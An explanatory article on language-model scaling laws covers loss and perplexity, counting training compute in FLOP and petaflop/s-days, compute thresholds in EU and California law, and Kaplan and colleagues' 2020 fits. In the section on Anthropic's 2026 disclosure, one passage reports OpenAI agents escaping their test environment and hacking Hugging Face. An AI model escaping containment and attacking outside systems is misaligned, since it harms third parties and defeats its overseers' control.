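# Scaling of language-model loss with training compute, and the petaflop/s-day

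## What the loss measures, and what a power law looks like

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Its loss measures how bad those estimates are, so a lower loss means better predictions. Since the late 2010s researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve, close to a power law, as they train models with more computation. They call such regularities neural scaling laws, and AI companies use them to plan large training runs. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers compare their models by loss, partly to inform shared safety standards.

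### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which often has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build that vocabulary, starts from single bytes (the units in which computers store text; an English letter takes one) and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry. As a result, common words end up as single tokens and rare words are split into several.

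Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them. Sizes such as "7 billion parameters" normally include the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers that the rest of the model processes.

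Developers set the parameters in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is the base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further with example answers to imitate and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or actions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge and post-training as the stage that lets the model access it. The curves of loss against compute describe pretraining. Researchers usually measure the loss on the base model because reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn reward, which may not be the most likely continuations of ordinary text.

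### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

To score a model, researchers run it over a text that already exists. At each position they look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In Raschka's example the text is "I really like chocolate": the model receives the first three words, and what counts is the probability it gave to "chocolate". The cross-entropy loss is the average, over all positions, of minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

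L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, tᵢ is the token at position i, and the sum runs over all T positions. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural; dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts it to bits.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 to the three tokens of a text, its losses on them are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91 nats, with a mean of 2.30. Raising e to the mean gives the perplexity, which is 10 here. A model that assigned equal probability to ten possible tokens at every step would have the same perplexity.

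Only the probability of the actual token enters the sum, so probability given to a sensible alternative does not lower the loss. Confident mistakes raise it sharply. If the third token had received 0.0002 instead of 0.02, its loss would have been 4.6 nats higher. A loss of zero would require certainty about every token, while an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a loss of ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats. Small differences in loss matter because the scale is logarithmic. A fall of 0.1 nats means that the probability of the actual token has risen by about 10% on (geometric) average across the text.

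Cross-entropy loss is also called log-perplexity. Pachocki treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent, and they are for ranking models on the same text, since a lower loss always means a lower perplexity. But their values differ, and a chart of perplexity has a different shape from a chart of loss.

### Prediction as compression

The loss also measures how much space the text would take up if the model were used to compress it. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, and arithmetic coding makes it practical. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice that belongs to the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the second token, and so on. With the probabilities above, the slice shrinks to a width of 0.5, then 0.05, then 0.001. Identifying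 a slice of width 0.001 takes about ten binary digits, which is the total loss of the three tokens in bits, give or take a digit for rounding. Better predictions leave a wider slice, which takes fewer digits to identify. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tried this with real models in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, compressed a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard tool gzip. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, also beat formats designed for images and audio, though it was trained mainly on text. It compressed image patches to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC.

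These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, and including it makes the "compressed" Wikipedia about fourteen times the size of the original. Loss and code length are still exactly equivalent, apart from rounding, and this equivalence is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as training a compressor.

### Held-out data

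Language models are commonly trained on Wikipedia, so part of Llama 2's result may come from memorization. A model that has processed a passage during training can give its tokens high probabilities without being any better at predicting new text. Researchers therefore measure the loss on held-out data, which is text they keep out of training. A good held-out set is large enough that chance has little effect on the average, and it stays the same for every model on the curve. For example, the held-out set in *Byte Language Models* (2026) has 18,523 documents from sources including web pages, books, Reddit, Wikipedia and computer code.

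Held-out text is hard to keep out of the training set because public documents get copied, and a copy may slip in. Private text avoids most of this problem. OpenAI's published measurements use a fixed held-out dataset from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI has scored 13 models on this dataset since GPT-3.5. Because the dataset is private, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements.

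### Which losses can be compared

Suppose a second model assigns the three-token text above the same total probability, 0.001, but its tokenizer splits the text into six tokens. The total loss is still 6.91 nats, but the loss per token is now 1.15 nats and the perplexity drops from 10 to 3.2, although the two models predict the text equally well. The effect can be large in practice. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes a model evaluated on a language whose script was absent from its training data. The tokenizer breaks the text into very small units, down to single bytes, and the larger token count lowers the perplexity, misleadingly suggesting that the model handles the language well.

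The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

If the example text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.83 bits per byte, whichever way the tokenizer cut it.

Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, though many papers call it tokenizer-independent. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and found that some vocabularies still scored better than others. The best vocabulary size was about 24,000 tokens on English web text and about 117,000 on Russian text. Byte-pair encoding makes single tokens out of strings that are common in the tokenizer's training text, so even a uniform guess over the vocabulary favours ordinary text over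 gibberish.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric avoids this kind of problem entirely. When untrained models make different predictions, no metric can have three desirable properties at once: only the true distribution of text gets the best score, equal predictions get equal scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte lacks the third property. It is still a fair measure of something narrower, the number of bits a tokenizer and model together need to encode a given text, and most comparisons of loss require only that. Models that share a tokenizer don't have this problem and can be compared by loss per token.

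Loss also depends on the text, whatever the units, because some text is easier to predict. *zip2zip* (2025) reports perplexity per byte, which is 2 raised to the bits per byte. For the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-3, it is about 1.5 on Wikipedia articles and about 1.8 on the Pile, a mixed collection of many kinds of text, or roughly 0.6 and 0.8 bits per byte. A weaker model tested on the easier text could therefore appear to beat a stronger one tested on the harder text. For the same reason, we can't tell which of two companies' models predicts better by comparing one company's loss on its own code with the other's loss on a different collection.

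### What a power law looks like

A power law connects two quantities so that multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss and training compute it reads

L = a × C^(−α)

where C is the total number of floating-point operations in training (FLOP, often reported in petaflop/s-days), a sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast it falls. Exponential decay, which is easy to confuse with it, multiplies the loss by a fixed factor each time a fixed amount of compute is *added*. In the invented numbers below, both curves start at 8 and reach 4 when compute goes from 1 unit to 10.

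| Compute (units) | Loss under a power law | Loss under exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 1 | practically 0 |

The exponential curve halves the loss for every 9 units added and is soon indistinguishable from zero. The power law halves the loss for every tenfold increase, so it keeps falling, but each halving takes ten times as many added units as the one before.

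On ordinary axes, the power law drops steeply at the left edge and then has a long tail that looks flat. On logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. The power law becomes a straight line on these axes, because taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log L = log a − α log C. The slope of the line is the exponent, −0.30 in this example. A decaying exponential curves downwards more and more steeply on the same axes, and is straight only if the horizontal axis is ordinary and the vertical one is logarithmic.

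The straight line makes the pattern easy to see and tempting to extend, but it obscures how much more compute each improvement takes, since an inch to the right may represent ten times as much. The line would level off if some of the loss were irreducible, meaning that no model could remove it. Because the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a line that is straight for loss is curved for perplexity. In the table's power law, perplexity falls from about 55 to 7.4 as the loss halves from 4 to 2, but only to 2.7 as the loss halves again to 1.

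### An early survey of the regularity

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu had already found such lines in several fields of deep learning, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took nested subsets of each training set, each about twice the size of the last, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each subset size, they searched for the model that did best on a fixed validation set that shared no data with the training set. The experiments took about 50 GPU-years. In every field, the error fell as a power law in the amount of training data.

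| Task | Error measured | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | Cross-entropy loss | −0.066 | 14% |
| Language modelling, by character | Cross-entropy loss | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | Wrongly predicted tokens | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 51% |

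Speech and images behave much like the invented example. Loss falls far more slowly for language, where the exponent is −0.066 and halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times the data. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5, four times the data would halve the loss. Hestness and colleagues could not explain the gap between the predicted and measured exponents.

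Better methods lowered a without noticeably changing α. Two quite different designs of word model had almost exactly the same slope, and a change in the training algorithm for the character models shifted the curve down by about 5% without making it noticeably steeper. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image models did no better than guessing, and the power law held only beyond that point. The largest language runs rose above the line until the researchers tuned the training settings more carefully, which closed much of the gap. The law therefore describes well-tuned runs, and a point above the line may only reflect poor settings.

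Hestness and colleagues varied the amount of data and adjusted the model size to suit it. They did not plot error against the total compute each run used.

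## How training compute is counted, and what a petaflop/s-day is

The horizontal axis of a plot of loss against compute shows the total amount of arithmetic used to train each model. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Computer engineers have long written FLOPS for floating-point operations *per second*, which measures a machine's speed, but AI researchers often write FLOPs for a number of operations. Writing FLOP for an amount and FLOP/s for a rate avoids confusing the two.

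Policy documents also confuse the total number of operations with the number per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report on AI laws, spells out the FLOPs in legal thresholds as "floating-point operations per second". No computer comes near 10^26 operations per second, but a large cluster of chips can perform 10^26 operations in a few months.

### The petaflop/s-day

A rate multiplied by a time gives an amount of work. "Peta" stands for 10^15 and a day has 86,400 seconds, so

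1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

A petaflop/s-day is a rate multiplied by a time, like a kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt is a rate of energy use, and a one-kilowatt heater uses one kilowatt-hour of energy in an hour, while a 100-watt lamp takes ten hours to use the same amount. Similarly, a cluster running at 10 petaflop/s completes one petaflop/s-day of work in 2.4 hours, and a machine running at a tenth of a petaflop/s takes ten days.

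Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, popularized the unit with *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of how much computation the best-known AI results had taken. They called the unit a "mental convenience" and rounded it to 10^20 operations. They measured the compute used to train a single model because they expected it to track the power of the best models more closely than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre would. They counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation, whatever the precision of the numbers. They tried to estimate the operations the chips actually performed, which are always fewer than the hardware's theoretical maximum.

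### Two ways to estimate the compute of a training run

When a paper described its model in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations. For one version of ResNet, an image classifier, the published figure was 11.4 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image. They multiplied this by 2 because each pair is two operations, by 3 to cover both the forward and backward passes, by the 1.2 million training images, and by the 128 times the model was trained on the full set. The result is about 10^19 FLOP, or 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

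Where the details were missing, they multiplied the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time and the utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They usually assumed 33% for graphics chips (GPUs) and 17% for ordinary processors. For example, AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, took five to six days on two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each:

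2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

For several systems they could do both calculations, with these results in petaflop/s-days.

| System | Counting operations | Chips × time × utilization |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural architecture search (network design) | 22 | 31 |

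The two methods never differ by more than about 40%, well within the factor of two to three that Amodei and Hernandez aimed for. That is accurate enough for a chart whose axis spans many powers of ten.

Their chart showed that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold by the time of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. In an addendum that went back to 1959, they found that compute had doubled roughly every two years until 2012. They thought no one should be confident that the fast growth would stop soon, though they expected cost to limit it eventually. Growth has since slowed a great deal. Had it continued at tenfold a year, the largest runs of 2026 would have taken around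 5 × 10^31 FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times what Anthropic reports for most of its models of that year.

### Six operations per parameter per token

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out a short formula for counting a language model's operations. They worked with transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. To process a token, the model represents it as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another.

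A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token in the forward pass, in which it computes its predictions, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. For example, a matrix that turns a list of three numbers into a list of two has six parameters. Each parameter multiplies one of the input numbers, and the product is added to a running total, so the step takes six multiplications and six additions.

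Training also requires a backward pass, in which the program goes through the matrices from last to first and works out how to change them. At each matrix it does two calculations, each about as large as the forward one:

- It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the matrix's parameters. The program uses this result to adjust them.
- It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the matrix's inputs. The program needs this result to continue with the matrix before.

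Over the whole model each calculation costs about 2N, so the backward pass costs 4N, twice as much as the forward pass. The total is 6N per token, and for D training tokens

C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

D is the number of tokens the model processes, so a text it processes twice counts twice. Kaplan and colleagues write the formula as C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of batches.

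Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding parameters out of N, their parameter count. Looking up a token's embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the model's last step, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, can be a large share of the arithmetic in a small model. In a model with 12 layers that represents each token as 768 numbers and uses their 50,257-token vocabulary, this step adds about 45% to the arithmetic in the forward pass. In the largest models it adds less than 1%.

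The formula also omits the operations used by attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Attention compares each token with those before it, and these comparisons involve no parameters of their own, so 2N doesn't include them. In the forward pass they take about 2 × l × n × d operations per token, where l is the number of layers, n is the number of tokens in the context (the text the model takes into account) and d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. Since N is about 12 × l × d² in the standard design, attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to the count. Kaplan and colleagues used contexts of 1,024 tokens, so they could ignore attention in any model whose d was far above 85. For GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model (n = 2,048 and d = 12,288), attention adds 1.4%. If OpenAI had trained the same model throughout on contexts of 131,072 tokens, attention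 would have added 89%, and 6ND would have given little more than half the true figure.

### GPT-3, and what the number means in chips

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP ≈ 3,650 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The small difference comes from rounding the exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. Both counts include the embedding parameters, which make up about 0.4% of this model.

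Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 1 petaflop/s with 16-bit numbers, and the newer B200 has a peak of about 2.25. At 40% utilization, an H100 takes two and a half days to do one petaflop/s-day of work, and a B200 takes 1.1 days. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take 11 years on one B200, or about four days on a thousand.

Chips fall short of their peak because they sit idle part of the time, waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. In a large cluster, broken hardware and restarts add further delays. Developers can raise utilization with better engineering, which makes a run shorter and cheaper without changing the number of operations the model requires. Operation counts are therefore better than chip-hours for comparing training runs across generations of hardware.

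### Where the count gets difficult

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and select only a few for each token. The skipped parameters are not used in the arithmetic for that token, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

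Number formats are a harder problem. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for this model with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. A plain count treats an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one as equal, as Amodei and Hernandez chose to do, although the 8-bit one takes less hardware and energy. The format also affects estimates from chip time. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. An outsider who assumed 33% utilization would get 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP from the chip's 16-bit peak speed, close to the figure from the formula, but twice as much from its 8-bit peak. The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit speeds is growing. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, says Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast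 with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, compared with twice as fast on older chips.

The chips may also repeat some operations. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard most of them and recompute them when needed. If the program repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8N operations per token. The usual convention is still to count 6N, because the repeated work saves memory but doesn't change what the model learns. A cluster that reaches 40% of its peak speed if every operation is counted reaches 30% by this convention.

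Most training runs never become a product, because developers run many small experiments to choose a design and some large runs fail. Whether to count these runs depends on the question. A scaling curve relates a model's loss to the compute of the run that produced it, so it excludes the experiments. The total compute used for a research result includes them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculates this total for innovations used in five leading open models by summing the compute of every model trained in the original papers. Amodei and Hernandez did the same for neural architecture search, an automated method of designing networks. Their figure of 22 petaflop/s-days covers all 12,800 networks trained during the search.

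Synthetic data is text written by another model, so some of the compute is used before training begins. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 operations per active parameter of the model that writes it. In distillation, a related technique, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each token. If the smaller model has N active parameters and the teacher has 3N, running the teacher over the training text takes 2 × 3N = 6N operations per token, as much as the training itself. The formula 6ND leaves out all of this, along with the compute used to train the teacher.

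In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers at 2N operations per token, a grader scores them, and the training program updates the parameters at 6N per token. The total is 8N per token if the program trains on every answer, and 14N for each token it keeps if it discards three answers out of four. Generating answers also uses chips less efficiently than training does, because the model produces one token at a time, so it takes a larger share of chip time than of operations. The loss curves describe pretraining, so they should be plotted against pretraining compute alone, not a company's total for a finished model.

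### Why plain FLOP has largely replaced the unit

The petaflop/s-day was convenient when well-known results took between a thousandth of a unit and a few thousand units. The largest runs now take millions, so the unit no longer keeps the numbers small. Its name also contains a rate, so it can be mistaken for a measure of speed, and the formula 6ND gives plain FLOP without any conversion. Lawmakers wrote their thresholds in plain operations, and the research group Epoch AI lists its estimates for individual models in FLOP. The petaflop/s-day now appears mainly in papers from around 2020, including those with the first curves of loss against compute. Converting a curve from one unit to the other changes the constant a in the power law but not the exponent, so on logarithmic axes the line moves sideways and keeps its slope.

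### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which is about 116,000 petaflop/s-days, or 32 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Such capabilities bring extra obligations. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

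California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or about 1.16 million petaflop/s-days. Ten thousand B200 chips at 40% utilization would pass the EU's threshold in 13 days and California's in a little over four months.

The two laws treat some of the hard cases differently. The California definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, failed runs or recomputed operations, and it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The preamble to the EU's Act explicitly includes the generation of synthetic data, so the same model could have a different compute total under each law.

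An advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate 6ND before training starts and so know in advance whether the law will apply. SB 53 makes this a criterion for the yearly review of its definitions, which California's Department of Technology must begin by January 2027. Another criterion is whether people outside the company can verify the answer, which is difficult with compute because companies rarely disclose N and D. Epoch AI had to infer the compute of two Anthropic models from their benchmark scores. It estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and labels both estimates "low-precision". Inferring compute from benchmark scores is somewhat circular if the purpose of the threshold is to identify capable models.

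In November 2026 California published recommendations for stricter rules. They include state-set baseline standards for all AI companies and mandatory independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). For now, SB 53 applies, with its figure of 10^26.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper with Kaplan and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. According to a LessWrong thread, McCandlish clarified that this figure includes post-training.

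In March 2025 a note on programmer Simon Willison's weblog (Willison, 2025) recorded Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Nesov, an outsider, had guessed that Anthropic first trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters, 120 training tokens per active parameter and 8-bit arithmetic. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov revised this down to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, with 16-bit arithmetic, which by the formula comes to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Both totals are guesses, and they differ by a factor of about four even though Nesov follows the subject closely.

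McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov points out that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well be above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic also has an interest in appearing efficient, but the disclosure supports a policy that would regulate more of its own models. Since June 2026 the company has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

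Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, made a broader argument the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms have driven so much recent progress that a model's pretraining loss is now a much better guide to its abilities than the compute used to train it. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He also thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If so, a threshold on single runs misses a growing part of the compute that improves models.

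McCandlish also blamed reliance on the compute threshold for a gap in California's AI safety law, SB 53. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. But SB 53 limits reporting by type of harm as well as by compute. For example, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A lower compute threshold might therefore not have brought the hack under the law.

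## The first curve of loss against compute, and its extension to GPT-3

Hestness and colleagues had related loss to the amount of training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, also related it to model size and training compute. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days and left embedding parameters out of both model size (N) and compute (C).

### The models and the text

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million documents containing 22.9 billion tokens. The documents were web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, a rough sign that someone had found the page interesting. The researchers kept 660 million of the tokens out of training and measured the loss on them, averaged over contexts of 1,024 tokens. They also trained on subsets as small as 22 million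 tokens to see the effect of scarce data.

A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times, each time after a batch of 524,288 tokens. That is 131 billion tokens, or between five and six passes over the text. For the largest model, the training compute, estimated as 6ND, was about 14 petaflop/s-days.

The shape of the network made little difference. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. This held only when Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the parameter count, which put nearly all the networks on one line. With embeddings included, networks with different numbers of layers fell on different curves. The kind of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, matched transformers on tokens early in the context but fell behind on later ones.

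The same models had a somewhat higher loss on other text, such as books and Wikipedia, but it fell in parallel with their loss on WebText2. So the slope did not depend much on the test text. All the models were trained on the same text, however, so these experiments did not measure how much different training text would change the slope.

### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each of three cases, in which only model size, only data or only compute limits the model's performance.

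| What is scarce | Fitted loss (nats per token) | Cut in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Data (D) | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute (C, in petaflop/s-days) | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% |

In the second row, D is the number of tokens in the training set, not counting repeat passes. The researchers ended each of those runs when the loss on the test text stopped falling.

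The formulas can be rewritten as power laws of the form a × C^(−α). In the third row, a is (3.1 × 10^8)^0.050, or 2.66, which is the loss at one petaflop/s-day. The large constant inside the brackets is the compute at which the line would reach a loss of 1 nat. It depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning.

None of the formulas includes an irreducible loss term, so in each the loss approaches zero as the resource grows without limit. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this was impossible, because nobody can predict ordinary text with certainty. They left the term out because the loss in their data showed no sign of levelling off. They had no theory to explain the power laws, and chose them because they fitted the data far better than alternatives such as a logarithm.

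When model size and data are both limited, one equation covers the two:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here N_c and D_c are constants like those in the table, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. The second term vanishes when data are plentiful, leaving the law for model size. If the model grows while the data stay the same, the first term vanishes and the loss levels off at a value set by the amount of data. To avoid that penalty, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data. By this estimate, WebText2 was just large enough for a model with a billion parameters, and the largest models did overfit slightly, fitting peculiarities of the training text that do not recur in new text.

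### The lower edge of many training curves

The compute law differs from the other two because the same amount of compute can train a small model for a long time or a large one briefly. Researchers can measure the loss throughout a run, so each run produces a curve of loss against the compute used so far. The table gives losses for three model sizes, calculated from the equation that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to such curves.

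| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 10 million parameters | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

At 0.01 petaflop/s-days, the smallest of the three models has the lowest loss, but further training hardly lowers it. The largest model has a much higher loss at first, because it uses a hundred times as much compute per token and has processed few tokens. By 1 petaflop/s-day, the largest model has the lowest loss.

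For each amount of compute, Kaplan and colleagues found the model with the lowest loss after training with that amount. These points form the lower edge of the loss curves, and the compute law is a straight line fitted to that edge on logarithmic axes. The researchers left out single-layer networks because the change from one layer to two makes a visible lump in the edge at about 10^−5 petaflop/s-days.

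Most models on the edge are therefore still improving when the next size overtakes them. The edge thus depends on how well models perform partway through training. Kaplan and colleagues list as a caveat that short runs might tolerate a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes the parameters, and that they had not tried this.

### Correcting for batch size

A fixed batch of 524,288 tokens also wasted some compute. Each update moves the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the latest batch, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction. Doubling a small batch improves the estimate enough to nearly halve the number of updates, so the run uses about the same number of tokens. Once the estimate is good, a larger batch barely reduces the number of updates, and most of the extra tokens are wasted.

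The critical batch size, B_crit, marks the change from one situation to the other. Suppose a run reaches a certain loss after S updates and E tokens. With enormous batches it would need S_min updates, the fewest possible, and with tiny batches E_min tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that language models obey a relation known from earlier work on other neural networks:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

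They define B_crit as E_min/S_min. A run with batches of exactly this size needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens. For a batch of any size B, the relation gives E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit). Compute is proportional to tokens, so the least compute that could have reached the same loss is

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

The critical batch size depends on the loss and hardly at all on the model. It is about 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens, so it doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. At a loss of 4 nats it is around 270,000 tokens, and a run with the standard batch uses about three times the minimum compute. At 3 nats it is about 1.1 million tokens, and the run uses only 1.5 times the minimum. Kaplan and colleagues could not have set the batch to the critical size at the start, because that size keeps growing during the run.

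The waste is worst in the smallest runs, so the raw curve is too high at its left end and too steep overall, with an exponent of 0.057. Replacing C with C_min gives the exponent of 0.050 in the table of power laws. Kaplan and colleagues advised using this corrected curve for predictions.

### Deriving the exponent

The exponent of the compute law can also be calculated from the results of other fits. For a model of N parameters after S_min updates, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

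L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S

with α_N = 0.077 and α_S = 0.76. The first term is the loss the model would reach after unlimited training. The second is how far it still has to go.

With compute fixed, a larger model lowers the first term but leaves compute for fewer updates, which raises the second. The loss is lowest when the second term is α_N/α_S, or about 10%, of the first. A run on the lower edge therefore stops when its loss is about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Researchers at the time more often trained until they were within about 2% of that level. By these equations, stopping at 10% instead of 2%, with a model 2.7 times as large, reaches the same loss with 65% less compute.

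The ratio of the two terms is the same for every amount of compute, so both are fixed shares of L. This fixes how each ingredient of the run has to grow as the loss falls:

- N grows as L^(−1/α_N).
- S_min grows as L^(−1/α_S).
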